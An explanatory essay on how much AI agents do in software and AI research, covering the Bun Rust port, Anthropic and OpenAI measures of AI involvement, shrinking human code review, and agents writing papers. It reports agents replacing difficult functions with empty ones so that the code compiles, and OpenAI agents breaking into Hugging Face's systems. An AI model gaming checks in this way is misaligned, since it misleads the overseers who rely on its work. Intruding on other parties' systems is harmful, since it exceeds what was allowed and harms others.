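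When something went wrong, Sumner usually corrected the agents' instructions rather than the code. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that hid or wiped out each other's changes. He had Claude add a rule against those commands and restarted the work. Later, agents told to make everything compile replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Rasmussen and Goodstein expected operators to complete a system's design in this way when something happened that the design didn't cover. But a plant operator deals with one event at a time, while each of Sumner's rules applied to every agent from then on.

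He could not have checked all of the code himself. The port added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them once at 600 lines an hour would take about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. He supervised both the agents that wrote the code and the agents that reviewed it. He read a lot of the code next to the original, but in his review he mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences.

Sumner trusted the result mainly because of Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite is written in a third language, so it could test the Zig and Rust versions in the same way. He says nobody deleted or skipped any tests. The port still introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, mostly where the same code behaves differently in the two languages. For example, one kind of check in Zig always runs the code inside it, but Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the finished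 program, so the code inside it doesn't run.

The Rust port of Bun is in serious use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Sumner estimates that the computing cost about $165,000 and that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He adds that Bun would never have spent that year on a translation, so the agents did not take work away from three engineers.

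Translating a program into another language suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines the right result. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days, so most of the 11 days went on getting the new code to compile and pass the tests. For an entirely new product, someone would first have to decide what the tests should check.

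### How the companies measure the human share

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

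In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely. By Anthropic's own count, a person took part in all the work it measured.

The company based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, so it may give too little weight to work that leaves little writing behind, such as a conversation about which idea to drop. People probably do the most in this kind of work.

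OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses different measures. In September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

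OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how agents had done on tasks from its researchers. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't distinguish a correction that saved the task from a passing remark. It also leaves out failed tasks and unclear outcomes, so it can't show how many tasks would have failed without help. Waymo's figures have a similar gap. But OpenAI's figure does mean that in a substantial minority of these successful tasks, the agent had no help after the first instruction.

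By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend an hour on something a person would do in ten minutes, or the reverse.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This may not mean that agents did little planning, because planning can take much less text than coding. A decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. A change in the researchers' habits is more informative. Several teams held regular sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

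All of these figures are self-reported. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the breadth and framing of its questions. The September index avoids some of these problems by using work records, but Anthropic still chose the records and did the counting. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators work on its premises with access similar to that of its own staff, and they might be able to check the index.

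### More code than people can review

AI agents already take too many actions for people to approve each one. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000. According to Mint, other software flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. The developers who started the agents may also have watched some of them, but software now approves most individual actions.

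People still do much of the checking of pull requests, which are larger units of work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, and they did so in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Some of the rise had other causes, and the researchers' preferred estimate is that AI alone multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

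| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person other than the author reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. People responded by reviewing more. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that a second person looked at rose from 89 to about 211. But the number that no second person looked at rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

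A smaller share of the remaining human reviews also included comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Approval records don't show whether reviewers read the code, and good code may need no comment.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. AI-assisted requests from people with little responsibility for the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The opposite was true of code that people wrote alone, which is the more desirable pattern.

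*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI code repositories. A second person reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for who had contributed the code. For "fleet operators", who appear to be people running many agents at once, the share fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. These contributors were therefore already getting less review than others before such agents were in use.

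Less human review has not yet visibly lowered code quality. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later undid declined slightly, and developers weren't especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. The AI reviewers may be catching what people used to catch, or people may never have caught much. The reviewer formula from chess implies that a second person who finds few errors adds little once the code is good. The damage may also be slow to appear, since undone changes and quick fixes don't reveal code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues consider their results evidence only against a sudden drop in quality, and they studied a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

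Code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code. If only the agent and one hurried developer have looked at a change, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators who learn how a plant behaves by running it.

Companies have a strong incentive to cut human review further, because review accounts for more of the remaining delay as agents get faster. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and four to review. If an agent cuts the writing time to 36 minutes, the whole job takes 4.6 hours and is about 2.2 times as fast as before. Even if writing took no time, the four-hour review would limit the speedup to 2.5 times. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has encountered it, with human review now the constraint.

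### Papers that their judges rejected

Tests can show whether code works, but not whether a research question has been answered well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used human graders instead. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble the data a model is suited to. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

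The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

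The agents struggled with deciding what to do. They began with ideas much like the original authors' but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent used even half of its running budget. One author complained that the agent had tried a few signals, found nothing, and made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no useful signal existed.

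The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviews contained many of the criticisms that human experts later made, so finding the faults wasn't the main difficulty. But the serious criticisms were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of trying a different approach. A human supervisor who checked in after five hours might have told them to change approach, and those few minutes of work could have made a large difference. The study had no such supervisor, so it shows where agents fail alone but not how well a person and an agent would do together.

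Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to try other models, including Claude Fable 5, which Sumner used. Conferences have accepted a few papers written largely by AI, which is some evidence on the other side, but a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

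These findings are compatible with OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern, because OpenAI's definition of the term covers well-defined tasks under human direction, and the agents in the study failed at defining the task themselves.

### A lasting arrangement or a stage

On one reading, developers and researchers have become supervisors and will remain so. In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures, according to a summary by The Decoder. In one, people keep control of the direction, but AI makes them so productive that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. Such a company would be a cooperative system in which each person supervises a very large number of agents.

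Human supervision may instead be temporary, as Licklider expected his partnership between people and computers to be. Another scenario Anthropic describes is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. According to Verdict, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested that some models could do this within two years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In Anthropic's remaining scenario, progress stalls, which the company considers unlikely because it sees no sign of a slowdown.

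OpenAI could meet its 2028 target without removing human supervisors, because it describes an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced the target in October 2025, along with the goal of an AI research intern by September 2026. The company says it met the intern goal on time, which makes the 2028 target somewhat more credible, although OpenAI judged its own success. But the intern's tasks are well defined, and agents already do such tasks well. An automated researcher would also have to choose its questions and recognise dead ends, and there is little evidence in the 2026 papers that agents can do either.

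Anthropic's index doesn't settle whether shared control is a passing stage or a lasting arrangement. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is very fast, but it is a move from close direction to supervision, and work at AL4 still has a supervisor. The evidence for a passing stage would be stronger if a substantial kind of research reached AL5 and outsiders judged the results to be good, or if people had to intervene in fewer and fewer long tasks. Shared control would look more lasting if people kept having to intervene as the models improved, or if companies cut human review and later had to restore it.

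People could also keep their role by choice. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so people at OpenAI can still decide to stop. However, being able to stop a system is different from helping to run it. The directors of RATP could close line 1 of the Paris metro, but they don't help to drive its trains. Developers who could halt their agents but no longer read what the agents wrote would be in much the same position.
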